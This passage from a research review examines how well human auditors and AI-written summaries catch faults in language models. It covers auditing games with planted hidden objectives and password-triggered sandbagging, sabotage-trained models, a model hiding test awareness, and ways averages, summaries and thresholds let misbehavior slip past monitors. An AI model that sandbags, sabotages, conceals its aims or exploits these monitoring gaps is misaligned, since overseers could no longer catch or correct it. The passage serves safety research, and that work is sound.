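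In the study by Casper and colleagues, people did best when they saw the images from all nine tools together, but the small lead could be due to chance. The tools failed on different triggers, so if the extra images did help, their variety may have mattered more than their quantity. Furby also varies the amount of explanation, from none to several kinds at once, with both an accurate and an inaccurate model, but its aim is to study how people work alongside a model rather than how they audit one.

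*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) studies the task closest to an audit, which is deciding whether a model was trained on toxic comments using between one and five of its most important SAE features. The paper calculates how much each number of features could improve an ideal reader's decision. The improvement grew up to three features and then leveled off, about 4 percent short of what the full explanation could provide.

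That result may not hold for audits in general, because the paper used a language model to simulate the human judges and named the fault in the question. If it did hold, reviewers could save a good deal of time by stopping after three features, but a reviewer who doesn't know the fault can't easily tell which three to read.

None of these studies randomly assigned some reviewers more time than others, which would most directly test whether human time limits an audit. The closest substitute is Kim and colleagues' analysis of their experts' combined labels. Individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, pairs scored 0.50 to 0.54, and all three together scored 0.62. Tripling the reviewer time seems to have raised the score by more than half.

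Most of that gain comes from how the study chose its test features. At least one expert had labeled each of the 233 features by hand, so combining the three experts' labels replaced every label the software had guessed with a human one. On their own, the experts' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the software's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. Three experts together therefore did no better than one expert did on the features that expert had read. Across the three sessions, the extra coverage corrected a net 158 labels, and majority voting corrected a net 9.

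More reviewer time therefore helped experts cover more features rather than judge each one better. But the three experts together had hand-labeled only 1.4 percent of the 16,384 features. The rest still depended on the software for their labels, and a few more hours of reading would have reduced that share very little.

### Whether trained experts would do better

Unlike online recruits paid $2.50 a session, professional auditors know the methods, have more time and can run their own experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that expertise may confound the results of user studies, because an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to other people, or vice versa. The poor results of the 1,000 people who looked at the images in the study by Casper and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about what a trained auditor would see.

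Training may still not solve the problem. Lincroft and colleagues cite research showing that machine learning practitioners also trust interpretability tools too much and use them for purposes the methods don't support. The experts in the DECODE study had one to three years of interpretability experience, but they often disagreed about the same feature. Their agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling an explanation good.

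Expertise also cannot supply evidence that an explanation lacks. If explanations of ordinary X-rays give no clear sign that a model relies on a hospital tag, an expert who reads only those explanations will probably miss it too. Experts may be more likely to try other inputs, but most of these studies limited participants to a fixed set of material or a short session. Auditing games give expert teams more freedom to investigate, so they are a better test of what training adds.

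## What human auditors find in a limited number of hours

In an auditing game, a red team of researchers trains a model to have a particular fault. A blue team investigates the model without knowing what the fault is, and the organizers then compare the blue team's findings with the actual fault.

Because the organizers know which fault the red team planted, they can measure recall. If a game has one planted fault, recall is the share of teams that find it. The organizers can also measure false alarms, but only if the red team includes some models without the fault.

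### A model with a hidden objective

Much later work builds on a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Four teams investigated the model described earlier, which exploits biases in reward models and conceals this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* how the researchers made it. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The teams had to work out the objective behind these habits, which is harder than noticing a single habit.

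Sheshadri and colleagues report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded, all with access to the model and its training data. The team without the data failed, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on samples of that data. The data included descriptions of the invented paper, so a team could find the answer directly by searching for the right words.

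Even the interpretability evidence depended partly on the training data. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SAE used in the original game had been trained on the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente's team suggests that such an SAE may work as a complicated search tool for incriminating data. Outside auditors without the training data would probably succeed less than three times in four.

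The result also depends on how well a model has learned to hide its objective. When Marks and colleagues got their model to write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 percent of samples revealed something about the biases. The rate was 11.4 percent when they had it complete a text about an assistant's strange behavior, which gives a 91 percent chance of at least one revealing sample in 20 attempts. But both techniques almost always failed on a similar model that Sheshadri and colleagues built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained to resist confessing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from planted behaviors can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model.

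### Models that hide their abilities

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set explicit time limits and included models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means concealing abilities during a test. Developers use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a sandbagging model could be released with too few.

The blue team of three or four people received five models and their scores on a set of tests. In the final game, two of the models performed below their true ability unless the prompt contained a hidden password. One, Cedar, did so on most of the tests, and the other, Oak, only on a set of hacking challenges. The other three models were sound, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors could compare each model with a small model they knew was sound.

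| Part of the game | Time limit | Main methods | Sandbaggers caught | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game, with simpler models | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts, trying different prompts | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, first phase | 160 person-hours | The same, plus probes of the models' activations | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, second phase | 80 more person-hours | Training the models | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

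The time limits don't include the hours auditors spent preparing their methods before they received the models. The auditors used the same five models in both phases of the final game and did not learn their results between phases.

In the first phase, the auditors relied mainly on black-box methods. They read transcripts, used AI tools to summarize and compare them, and tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any produced a surprising jump in scores. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine, and the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They also gave a 95 percent chance that Yew, a sound model, was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of their trusted reference model with extra layers that only made it look bigger, and they had expected a bigger model to do better.

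The models' internals offered better evidence, but the auditors didn't trust it enough to rely on it. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to tell honest from dishonest statements. Cedar's deception scores were clearly elevated across many tests. But double negatives also set off the probes on other models, and the auditors could not be sure what the probes were detecting. Taylor and colleagues later judged that looking more closely at which tokens set off the probes could have made the auditors more confident, though probably not certain. More reading time might have helped.

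The auditors did not try SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, the researchers applied existing SAEs to Cedar and Oak and found some suspicious features, including ones related to hedging and programming errors. But the red team had made both models from the same original, and in that original the most active feature on the tests concerned refusing an unethical request, which an auditor could easily have taken as a sign of sandbagging too. The researchers remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped.

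In the second phase, the auditors trained most of the models on a single correct answer to a test and checked whether each model's score on that test jumped. Cedar's score jumped, and they correctly raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent. They lowered their estimate for Maple, which was not sandbagging, from 91 to 49 percent. But they also lowered their estimate for Oak, the other sandbagging model, from 93 to 49 percent. They had run out of time to set up this training for tasks that use tools, which included the hacking challenges on which Oak was sandbagging.

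Later experiments found that the training would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by 35 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues think this would have convinced the auditors, and that training Yew, which the auditors had no time to do, would probably have made them less suspicious of it. With both changes, the auditors might have been right about four of the five models instead of two, so more hours could have made a large difference in the second phase.

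The same is much less likely for the first phase. The auditors never found a principled way to tell a suspicious jump in scores from an innocent one, so more prompting would probably have produced more false alarms. By contrast, in the game run by Treutlein and colleagues, a single auditor working with an AI agent correctly sorted five models in two hours. The saboteurs in that game had no training in hiding what they did.

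### What each extra hour adds

The phases of the sandbagging game differed in both time and methods, so they do not show the effect of time alone. Scoring the same auditors at intervals isolates that effect better. One common score is AUROC, which here is the chance that auditors are more suspicious of a randomly chosen flawed item than of a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51, 0.56 and 0.59 for auditors of research records at 30, 60 and 90 minutes, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

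A simple model helps explain when more time should matter. Suppose an auditor finds a particular behavior at a constant rate of k per hour, so that it takes 1/k hours on average. The chance of finding it within t hours is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−kt)

where exp(−kt) is the chance of having missed it the whole time. Support for a curve of this kind comes from software design. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found that a model with a constant discovery rate fitted 11 studies of problems in user interfaces. They counted test users or evaluators rather than hours, so their result is better evidence about adding people than about giving one person longer.

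| Average time to find the behavior | k per hour | Found in 40 hours | Found in 80 hours | Found in 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.1 | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 100 hours | 0.01 | 33% | 55% | 80% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.001 | 4% | 8% | 15% |

Extra hours add little for behaviors that are very easy or very hard to find. An auditor will probably have found the easy ones already, and doubling the time spent on a very hard one still leaves only a tiny chance of finding it. After t hours, one more hour helps most with behaviors that take about t hours to find. Even for those, an extra hour raises the chance of discovery by about 0.9 percentage points after 40 hours and about 0.2 after 160. An audit's expected recall is the average of these chances over all the model's faults, so an extra hour can't raise it by more than these amounts.

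Changing k can have a much larger effect. If a better tool raised k from 0.001 to 0.01, the chance of finding the behavior in 80 hours would rise from 8 to 55 percent. Access to training data may have had a similar effect in the game run by Marks and colleagues.

A hint can also raise k. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues gave auditors pairs of similar models, one with a hidden fault. In one round, a small language model had learned to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. The auditors failed to identify the fault, though a hint to ask for stories about a person with cancer revealed that one model favored happy endings. In another round, they extracted the hidden instructions without any hints, but the researchers concluded that effective audits of language models generally need some clue about where to look. Without a clue, k may be so close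 to zero that more hours would hardly help.

The curve ignores false alarms, which were a large part of the trouble in the sandbagging game. It also treats k as constant, even though auditors may speed up as they learn about a model or slow down as they run out of ideas.

### Several auditors or one auditor for longer

If every auditor had the same k and worked independently, four people working 20 hours each would do as well as one person working 80. In practice, auditors have different skills and hunches. Suppose half of them would find a behavior at a rate of 0.05 per hour, and the other half would never think to look in the right place. One auditor chosen at random has a 49 percent chance of finding it in 80 hours, while four auditors working 20 hours each have a 78 percent chance that at least one finds it. Four do better because a single auditor may be someone who would never find the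 behavior, even with more time.

The advantage of four auditors over one shrinks if each person needs time to get to know the model. If that takes each auditor's first ten hours, the chance of success is about 48 percent for one auditor and 58 percent for four. The four also have to work separately, at least at first, since sharing an early theory could lead them all in the same direction. Someone also has to recognize the correct report if the other three disagree with it.

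Evidence from software security supports this. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) studied programs that pay outside researchers to report security flaws. A researcher's chance of finding another flaw in a program fell sharply as they found more. The study concludes that these programs benefit from having many researchers, because each one's skills and mindset limit what they test for.

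### Why games with human auditors give weak statistics

Human auditing games have too few players to measure recall precisely. If three of four teams succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 19 to 99 percent. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models across both games, and say they cannot estimate detection rates. Their auditors classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, but someone tossing a coin for each model would do that badly or worse 19 percent of the time.

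With so few teams, it is also hard to tell why a team succeeded. In the game run by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed was the one without training data. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. Lack of access still plausibly explains the failure, since the data contained the answer, but the result alone is weak evidence for this because the team could also have failed for lack of skill.

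Running the game again would help, but the same people can't play once they know the answer. They could investigate a new model, but someone would have to make it, and the auditors would bring expectations from the previous game. In the sandbagging trial, the auditors had caught one model by reading transcripts and had raised no false alarms. That success may have encouraged them to rely on the same approach in the final game, where it misled them.

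Estimating a success rate to within 10 percentage points could take about 96 independent teams. If each team spent the 240 person-hours allowed in the final sandbagging game, the total would be about 23,000 person-hours, or more than eleven years of full-time work for one person. With three or four people per team, the organizers would have to find roughly 290 to 380 qualified auditors who did not already know the answer. Testing whether a tool or a longer time limit improves the success rate would take even more auditors, because the organizers would also need a comparison group.

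## How summaries lose evidence of bad behavior

Once an audit produces thousands of transcripts, reviewers depend on scores and summaries, which mostly come from AI models. These reduce the amount of reading, but they can lose evidence in three ways. An average score can hide a few alarming transcripts among many ordinary ones. A summary of other summaries can omit something that the individual summaries reported correctly. A label can be too broad to show whether the behavior is serious.

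### Anthropic's blind audit of January 2026

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model would catch one that sabotages the company's work. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, two benign and three trained to commit sabotage. One of the three learned from examples of blatant sabotage, and the other two learned from mostly subtler examples.

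An auditing agent then ran about 2,100 sessions based on about 700 scenario descriptions. This is probably the count for each of the five models, which would make about 10,500 transcripts in total. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports about 1,800 sessions per model, from three runs of about 600 scenarios, and the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes the same design. Three runs of 700 scenarios would make 2,100 sessions.

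Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge all five models without knowing which were saboteurs. The agent supplied a written report on each model and average scores for various kinds of behavior, and Bowman could also open the transcripts. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model, so all five verdicts were correct.

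The reports and average scores alone would have exposed only the model trained on blatant sabotage. For the other two saboteurs, the overall report did not flag sabotage, and the average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. But the agent's summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by opening transcripts with high scores.

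Treutlein and colleagues think the summaries lost the evidence because all five models behaved erratically. One of the benign models, for example, gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Many transcripts showed some kind of misbehavior, so the sabotage did not stand out in the totals. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much less, and comparing the saboteurs' scores with its scores would have exposed all three. An audit that relies on summaries may therefore work only if the models are otherwise well behaved.

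The game also suited a human reviewer, who could sometimes identify a saboteur from a single transcript because the model had written out its intentions or done something plainly destructive. The game involved one auditor and five models, so the result shows that summaries can fail in this way but not how often they do.

### Averaging

Suppose that 20 of a model's 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the other 2,080 score 2. The 20 bad transcripts raise the average by

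(20 / 2,100) × (9 − 2) ≈ 0.067

which takes it from 2 to just under 2.07. A benign but slightly erratic model with an average of 2.1 would look worse.

Random variation could also hide the difference. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two models' averages is about 0.09, which is more than the saboteur's extra 0.067. Running four times as many sessions would halve the margin but would not help tell the saboteur from the erratic model.

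A list of the 50 highest-scoring transcripts would include all 20 bad ones. Reading them at five minutes each would take just over four hours, compared with 175 hours for all 2,100, and the first few would be enough to alert a reviewer. Five transcripts picked at random would have about a 5 percent chance of including a bad one. At the same pace, Bowman's two hours would have been enough to read 24 transcripts, or about five per model.

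The list works less well for an erratic model. If another 100 transcripts scored 9 for reasons unrelated to sabotage, the top 50 would contain, on average, about eight of the 20 sabotage transcripts, and the reviewer would have to tell them apart from the rest.

Averages also combine severity and frequency into one number. The Opus 4.6 card compares two models, one that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time and one that always helps sabotage a friend's birthday party. If the chemical weapons help scores 8, the sabotage help scores 2 and a refusal scores 0, both models average 2. Anthropic therefore adds histograms in an appendix, which separate the two cases but take longer to read. The alignment summary in Anthropic's September 2026 card still opens with a measure of overall misaligned behavior.

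Some faults, though, are easier to detect from averages than from individual transcripts. If a model deliberately does slightly poor work, the flaws in each transcript may look like honest mistakes, and only a comparison of average performance would reveal the pattern. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their auditing agents investigate this kind of fault effectively.

### Summaries of summaries

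*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-level system that Anthropic built to detect misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. At the first level, a model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the interaction itself can run to hundreds of thousands. At the second level, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern and cites representative interactions.

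The first level of summarization worked well. Anthropic staff compared summaries with the originals and rated 96 percent of them accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough. If 20 transcripts contain the same misbehavior and each summary has a 2 percent chance of leaving it out, on average fewer than one of the 20 summaries will omit it. Omissions at this level matter mainly for behavior that appears only once or twice.

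The second level is harder to check. Staff found the reports highly reliable, but their procedure was unlikely to reveal omissions. They read each report first and looked at the cited interactions and a random sample only if they agreed that the report pointed to misuse. If a report left the misuse out, they would have had no reason to compare it with the originals. Treutlein and colleagues could detect such omissions because they knew which models were saboteurs.

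Limited space is one likely reason that summaries lose evidence of bad behavior. Suppose an overall report has room for 15 patterns of behavior and the summarizer picks the most common. The report would leave out sabotage found in 20 transcripts if 15 other faults were each more common, which could easily happen with an erratic model. Working in batches could make this worse. If the summarizer reads 2,100 summaries in seven batches of 300, each batch would contain about three cases of sabotage on average. Those three may look like isolated slips, even if all 20 together would not.

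Anthropic's review of Opus 4.6's training avoided part of this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized several hundred thousand transcripts and then scored every summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Because each summary got its own score, the review could flag rare behaviors that a report might have left out in favor of common ones. It found many kinds of faults, including invented stock prices. Anthropic says it saw some of these kinds in "at least a few instances". The share of faults that the review missed is unknown.

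Another safeguard is to link each statement in a report to its source. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool whose reports contain excerpts from the original transcripts, which a reviewer can expand while reading. The tool leaves it to the reviewer to judge the agent's performance. Such links make false statements easier to catch, but they don't lead the reviewer to findings the report omits.

Sometimes the agent under review writes the summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' reports on their own work with the logs of 5,115 sessions. On average, a report included only 9.4 percent of the actions in its session. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's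 code, so the omissions don't look much like attempts to hide bad work. But a reviewer who read only the reports would not learn about most of what the agents did.

### Labels that are too coarse

*TraceSIR* (2026) describes software that writes reports on the errors AI agents make. It reduces the errors in each case to one standard label and then calculates how common each label is:

P(label) = number of cases with that label / total number of cases

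One agent might edit the wrong file by accident, while another deliberately disables a test it can't pass. If both cases are labeled "incorrect file edit", the reader can't tell them apart by how often the label appears. The software attaches the records of the cases a report refers to, so the reader can check them, but the label gives little reason to do so.

Some of Anthropic's audit scores are broad too. "Misaligned behavior" covers both helping people with misuse and harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. In the January audit, Bowman found many incriminating examples among transcripts with high scores in a less obvious category, "unprompted bizarre behavior". A reviewer who sorted transcripts only by their sabotage scores might have missed some of these.

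A label can also be accurate but make a serious fault look routine. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) discusses agents that cheated on a programming test by looking up the solution in the project's record of past changes. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the lookup "a routine investigation step". Programmers do consult that record regularly, but the model recognized the cheating only after the researchers gave it a report explaining the problem.

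Labels for a model's internal features have the same weakness. The Opus 4.5 card describes an SAE feature that Anthropic took to represent fraud or deception. The feature was active on descriptions of scams, but also when users asked the model to play a human character, including in a harmless case. Counting how often the feature was active would therefore overestimate how often the model was deceiving people.

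In another case from the same card, an early version of Opus 4.5 searched the web and found invented news reports of a scandal at Anthropic. It ignored them and gave the user a false summary of the results. A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was active, which on its own suggests a deceptive model. But a feature for ignoring prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document, was also active. Together, these features suggested that the model had taken the news reports for an attack and had learned in training to ignore such text without mentioning it. A summary that mentioned only the first feature would have pointed auditors toward a more alarming explanation.

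### Summaries of interpretability output

The January audit covered transcripts of behavior, not the models' internals. Averaging works the same way for both, but it may weaken internal evidence more because that evidence is recorded token by token. If a worrying feature is active on 5 tokens in a 1,000-token answer, averaging over the answer makes its signal 200 times weaker.

Persistent signals can survive summarizing, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. They counted how often the NLA's text mentioned each language in five such transcripts. The language the model switched to came up well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found English translations of prompts paired with answers in the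 original language.

Instead of averaging, an auditor can flag a transcript if the explanation of any one token looks suspicious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this rule on 50 random tokens from each transcript to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized it was in a test. The rule preserves isolated signs, but it also lets errors accumulate. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 percent of tokens would flag about 39 percent of harmless transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The researchers' grader flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts.

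They also tested what happens when someone rewrites or shortens a single NLA explanation. The researchers scored how well the NLA could still rebuild the activation, using the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is the original activation, x̂ the rebuilt one and x̄ the average activation. A score of 1 means the rebuilt activation is a perfect copy, and 0 means it is no better than guessing the average every time. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8 with their full explanations.

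Paraphrasing an explanation, translating it into French or shuffling its points lowered the score only slightly. Cutting the explanation to two or three sentences or rewriting it to remove contradictions lowered the score substantially. A full explanation can be about 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words, so the short version probably saves most of the reading time, but it leaves out information about the activation.

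Auditors may not need the missing information. The researchers designed the test to check whether the NLA's wording contained hidden information, and did not ask people to use the shortened text. Some of the information that helps rebuild an activation is about the passage's grammar or style, which an auditor can usually ignore. But although the results were noisy, deleting true claims from an explanation hurt the score more than deleting false ones, so some of the lost information is probably true.

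NLA explanations often get specific details wrong, but their broad themes are more reliable, and claims that recur across neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. A summary that keeps recurring themes and drops isolated details could therefore be more accurate than the text it came from. But it could also omit a detail the auditor needs if that detail appears only once.

A summary can mislead by leaving out where a theme appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 use a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A summary that mentioned deception without saying where it appeared would have supported the conclusion that the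 model had planned it.

A more basic limit on how far the January result carries over is that NLA explanations are harder to check. Bowman could check a suspicious score by reading the transcript. An NLA explanation is based only on a list of numbers, so checking it takes a second interpretability method or a new experiment. The individual summaries in January were also nearly always right, while NLA explanations make false claims at a substantial rate. Going back from the overall report to the individual items would probably still recover lost evidence, but take more time per item and produce more false alarms.

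### What reviewers would miss without summaries

Without summaries, people would never read most of this material. An NLA that wrote 500 tokens about each token of a 1,000-token transcript would produce about 375,000 words, which would take about 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 300,000 training transcripts at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

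Summaries can also reveal misbehavior that is hard to see in the original. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. Each click might be part of an ordinary software test, but a summary of hundreds of them could reveal a scheme to defraud advertisers.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested this kind of summary on agents carrying out malicious tasks. Monitors based on language models usually caught 65 to 85 percent of these tasks when they judged each step as it happened. In a test with one agent, two monitors caught more when they first summarized each step and then combined the summaries. The monitor using the newer model improved more. These results cover only malicious tasks, so they don't show whether false alarms also rose.

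Zhong and colleagues measured how summaries affect the order in which a reviewer sees possible problems. Their tool summarizes each action of an agent in about 20 words, leaving out details such as file names, and then groups similar actions. It directs reviewers to groups that are unusually common in one model or one set of tasks. In three collections of agent transcripts, the first confirmed case of cheating came on average at positions 1, 4 and 3 in the reading order, respectively. When the researchers grouped the raw text instead, it came at positions 3, 8 and 31. The last of these was slightly worse than the average for reading that collection in random order, which was position 29.

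Using the tool, the researchers also found a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a programming test. Agents could recover the code they were supposed to write from the project's history. After the organizers removed the history, one model's score (MiniMax-M2.5) fell from 50 to 19 percent. But the method depends on behavior repeating across runs, and Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehavior in a single run may not form a visible group.

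| What one summary covers | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Zhong and colleagues | First confirmed case at position 1 to 4, instead of 3 to 31 |
| One interaction | Sumers and colleagues | 98 percent of summaries complete enough |
| One task, usually of 8 to 10 steps | *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* | Monitors catch more malicious tasks |
| One model's audit, probably about 2,100 transcripts | Treutlein and colleagues | Overall report exposes one of three saboteurs |

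In these studies, summaries of a single action, interaction or task helped or did little harm, but summaries of a whole audit lost crucial evidence. The studies covered different faults and measured success differently, so they don't establish how much a summary can cover before it starts to lose such evidence. None of them measured the effect on recall directly by giving separate groups of reviewers the same transcripts at different levels of summary.

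The results still favor keeping a separate summary for each transcript over relying on one overall report. At a minute each, 2,100 summaries would take 35 hours to read, a fifth of the time needed for the transcripts. That is far more than the two hours Bowman had for five models, so a reviewer would still have to choose which summaries to read.

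## Choosing which outputs a person reads

Auditors can give a reviewer a few transcripts, graphs or explanations in full instead of a summary of everything. The reviewer sees none of the evidence in the other items, so the result depends heavily on how the auditors choose. They can pick items at random, start with the highest-scoring ones, or select every item that scores above a threshold.

### Random samples

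If a behavior is present in a share p of all items, the chance that n random items include at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior is present in 1 of 1,000 transcripts, a reviewer has to read about 2,995 random transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. If the behavior is present in 1 of 100 transcripts, the reviewer has to read 299, which takes about 25 hours.

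Random sampling doesn't require a theory of what is wrong with the model, and it lets reviewers estimate how common a problem is. If a reviewer reads n random items and finds nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95 percent confidence), so 300 clean transcripts suggest a rate below 1 percent. That is weak reassurance about a widely used model, since 1 percent of a million conversations is 10,000.

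The same problem arises inside a single transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to check 50 random tokens per response for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test. They found such signs in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. But in one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer who plans to retire it and is having an affair, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly stated. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the model stated its awareness in only a small part of them, which a random sample of 50 tokens can miss.

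Suppose that 20 tokens in a 4,000-token response have telling explanations. A reviewer who read the explanations for 50 randomly chosen tokens would have a 22 percent chance of seeing at least one of the telling ones. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the reviewer would have to read the explanations for about 600 tokens.

More samples might not have fixed the blackmail result, because the NLA's text for tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention a test either. The position of the tokens can matter more than their number. In the model trained to exploit reward-model biases, the NLA referred to those biases most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers knew to look there because Lindsey and colleagues had already found related features at that marker.

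### Ranking by a score

Ranking puts the most suspicious items first, and the reviewer reads down the list until time runs out. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this on about 6,100 questions about company accounts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 30 percent of them wrong, and Wang trained a probe on its activations to predict which answers were wrong. Wang calculated that a reviewer who read the top fifth of the answers would see 45 percent of the errors if the probe ranked them, 37 percent if they were ranked by asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 20 percent if they were in random order.

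The probe helped most with confident errors, where the model gave the same wrong answer in eight further attempts. The top fifth of the probe's ranking contained 40 percent of these, compared with 23 percent when the model judged its own answers. The advantage varied by model, and for Llama-3.1-8B the probe caught no more errors overall than a combination of signals from the model's output.

In this setting, reading the first 10, 20 and 30 percent of Qwen's answers in the probe's ranking caught 27, 45 and 58 percent of the errors. Each additional tenth added less than the one before, but more than the 10 percentage points that random reading would add.

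Outputs ranked as low-risk can still contain serious errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked about 46,500 machine translations of Buddhist texts by their risk of error. It estimated that the top fifth contained 40 percent of the major errors, and that a reviewer would have to read about 17 translations there to find each one. The second fifth contained another 23 percent. The bottom fifth contained an estimated 12 percent, which a reviewer who read everything else would miss.

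Ranking may also fail on faults unlike those the score was built to find. If outputs are sorted by signs of flattery, one that shows a hidden loyalty could rank too low for the reviewer to reach it. When Wang trained a probe on one set of financial questions and used it on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. On the second set, it usually ranked answers less well than signals from the model's output did. Both sets concerned numbers in company reports, and an unknown fault may differ much more from the data a probe was trained on.

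### Thresholds and false alarms

With a ranking, reviewers can read a set number of the top outputs, so the amount of reading is fixed in advance. With a threshold, it depends on how many outputs score above it, which might be none for a sound model and thousands for an erratic one. Reviewers miss problems that score just below the threshold, as well as any that the detector doesn't detect.

The reading load depends mainly on false alarms. If a detector catches a share r of real problems and wrongly flags a share f of the other items, then

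precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a real problem, and that the detector catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless transcripts. It then flags 8 transcripts with real problems and 999 harmless ones. Reading all 1,007 at five minutes each takes about 84 hours, and fewer than 1 percent of them contain a real problem. The table shows what happens if the detector still catches 80 percent of the problems but raises fewer false alarms.

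| Harmless items wrongly flagged | Total flags | Real problems among them | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,007 | 8 | 0.8% | 84 hours |
| 1% | 108 | 8 | 7.4% | 9 hours |
| 0.1% | 18 | 8 | 44% | 1.5 hours |

Even the worst of these detectors is better than random sampling if the auditor needs only one example. By the sampling formula, an auditor who read 376 randomly chosen flagged transcripts would have a 95 percent chance of seeing a real case. That would take about 31 hours, compared with 250 hours for random transcripts. This holds only if the detector can pick up this kind of problem at all.

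Large-scale monitoring needs a very low rate of false alarms. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of work sessions by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff had deliberately provoked the agents, and none triggered the highest-level alert. If the monitor had wrongly flagged even 0.1 percent of 20 million sessions, staff would have had 20,000 false alarms to read.

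OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is some evidence of good recall. But employees can report only what they notice, so this is little evidence that the monitor catches misbehavior that looks like ordinary work.

Pre-release audits use the same approach on a smaller scale. According to *Section 4b*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model graded 1,000 evaluation transcripts for sandbagging and flagged 20 for people to read. In one, the tested model may have sandbagged by choosing a lower-scoring but still unfair submission "so as to appear less suspicious". In five others, it submitted a working answer and only then objected to the task on ethical grounds. Reading 20 transcripts would take under two hours at five minutes each, but the result doesn't show how many cases of sandbagging were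 among the other 980.

### From 1,000 graphs to ten

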